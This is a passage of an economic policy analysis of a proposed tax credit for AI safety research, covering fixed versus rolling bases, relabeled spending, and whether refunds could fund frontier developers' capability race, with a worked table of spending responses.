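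An increase-only credit can still be good value. Fornaro and Koski compared national schemes, and Fornaro reports that credits for increases were the most effective at raising research spending. The incentive depends heavily on the base, the starting level from which increases are measured. If the base rises with the previous year's spending, as it did in the original US credit, most of the incentive is lost. Congress can preserve the incentive by fixing the base in advance, so that a developer's extra spending this year does not reduce its credit next year.

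A fixed base also shifts money from shareholders to researchers. With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, a 25% credit raises spending from $400 million to $533 million, partly by raising pay 21%. If the credit covers all spending, the developers get $133 million back and still spend $400 million net. If it covers only spending above a fixed base of $400 million, they get $33 million back and spend $500 million net. Researchers get the same pay rise either way, but with the fixed base shareholders bear much of its cost.

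Some of the reported increase may be ordinary research under a new name. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) cites evidence of substantial relabeling after a change in Chinese tax rules. The benefit of relabeled work goes almost entirely to shareholders, because the developer hires no one and runs no new experiments.

### Whether the credit subsidizes the race

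Paying developers for work they already planned also raises a safety objection. If OpenAI was already going to spend $400 million on safety, a $100 million refund would free $100 million for anything else, including training a stronger model. The government would then be helping to fund the race that makes safety research urgent. Haykel describes developers as treating capability and safety spending as zero-sum, which raises the question of where they would spend the refund.

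Supporters can answer that the credit lowers only the price of safety work. A dollar of researchers' time costs the developer 75 cents if it goes to safety and a dollar if it goes to making the model more capable. With an unconditional grant, both would still cost a dollar.

Both arguments are correct, and which effect is larger depends on how the developer responds. The table assumes a planned safety budget of $400 million, an immediate 25% credit and no change in pay. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

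| Extra safety spending for a 1% fall in cost | Total safety spending | Credit | Developer's own money spent on safety | Money freed for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 461.9 | 115.5 | 346.4 | 53.6 |
| 1% | 533.3 | 133.3 | 400 | 0 |
| 2% | 711.1 | 177.8 | 533.3 | −133.3 |

At a response of 1%, the developer spends the whole credit on additional safety research. If the response is smaller, the credit frees money for other work. If it is larger, the developer also moves some of its own money into safety. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the long-run response for research in general is at least 1%. The estimate for large companies is about 0.5%, so a frontier developer would probably have some of the credit left over for other work.

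That amount would hardly matter to a company that can raise billions, which might train the same models without it. A smaller developer short of cash would be more likely to spend the money on catching up with rivals. The objection also applies to profitable groups, because Google can spend a tax saving as freely as OpenAI can spend a refund.

Economic models of the race show why extra money could matter for safety. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that the value of finishing first can weaken developers' incentive to be careful, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving every company more resources always brings forward the arrival of AI that matches people across most tasks,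 and it raises the risk of catastrophe when there are many competitors. When there are few, UChicago Harris (2026) explains, companies may use the extra resources to improve safety as well as capabilities.

Jensen and colleagues also find mixed effects from cheaper computing power. In their model, each developer divides its computing between performance and safety, and better performance can make a system harder to keep safe. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing devoted to them. If a 1% gain in performance makes safety 0.5% harder to achieve, doubling both uses of computing raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by 19%. If it makes safety 1.5% harder to achieve, the same doubling lowers those odds by 16%.

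They also find that a small subsidy to a single developer can reduce safety, while a very large one can increase it by putting the developer so far ahead that it no longer has to rush. A safety credit frees far less money than that.

These models describe money or computing power that a developer can use for anything. They therefore apply to the money the credit frees up, but they leave out its effect of making safety work cheaper. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier research by Han and colleagues, who found that rewarding safe development could reduce risk under some conditions. Tsoy finds that subsidies for safety investment can increase that investment. The credit might also slow the race slightly, because engineers who move to safety work stop making models more capable, and higher pay makes those engineers more expensive to replace.

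The lower price is less reassuring when the same work improves both safety and the product. Tsoy counts training a model on human feedback as a safety investment, but this training also makes chatbots more useful and easier to sell. A credit for it would speed up product development even if the developer followed every rule. Strict definitions of what qualifies would help more here than a choice between cash and carryforwards.

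A fixed base would limit the money that a credit frees. If Congress paid 25% only on spending above $400 million and the developer responded as in the 0.5% row, the developer would earn $15.5 million on $61.9 million of extra research. It would spend $46.4 million more of its own money on safety, so the credit would free nothing for a stronger model. But research budgets can more than double in a year. Within two or three years, ordinary growth could push most developers' spending far above the base, and the credit would again pay for work they had already planned.
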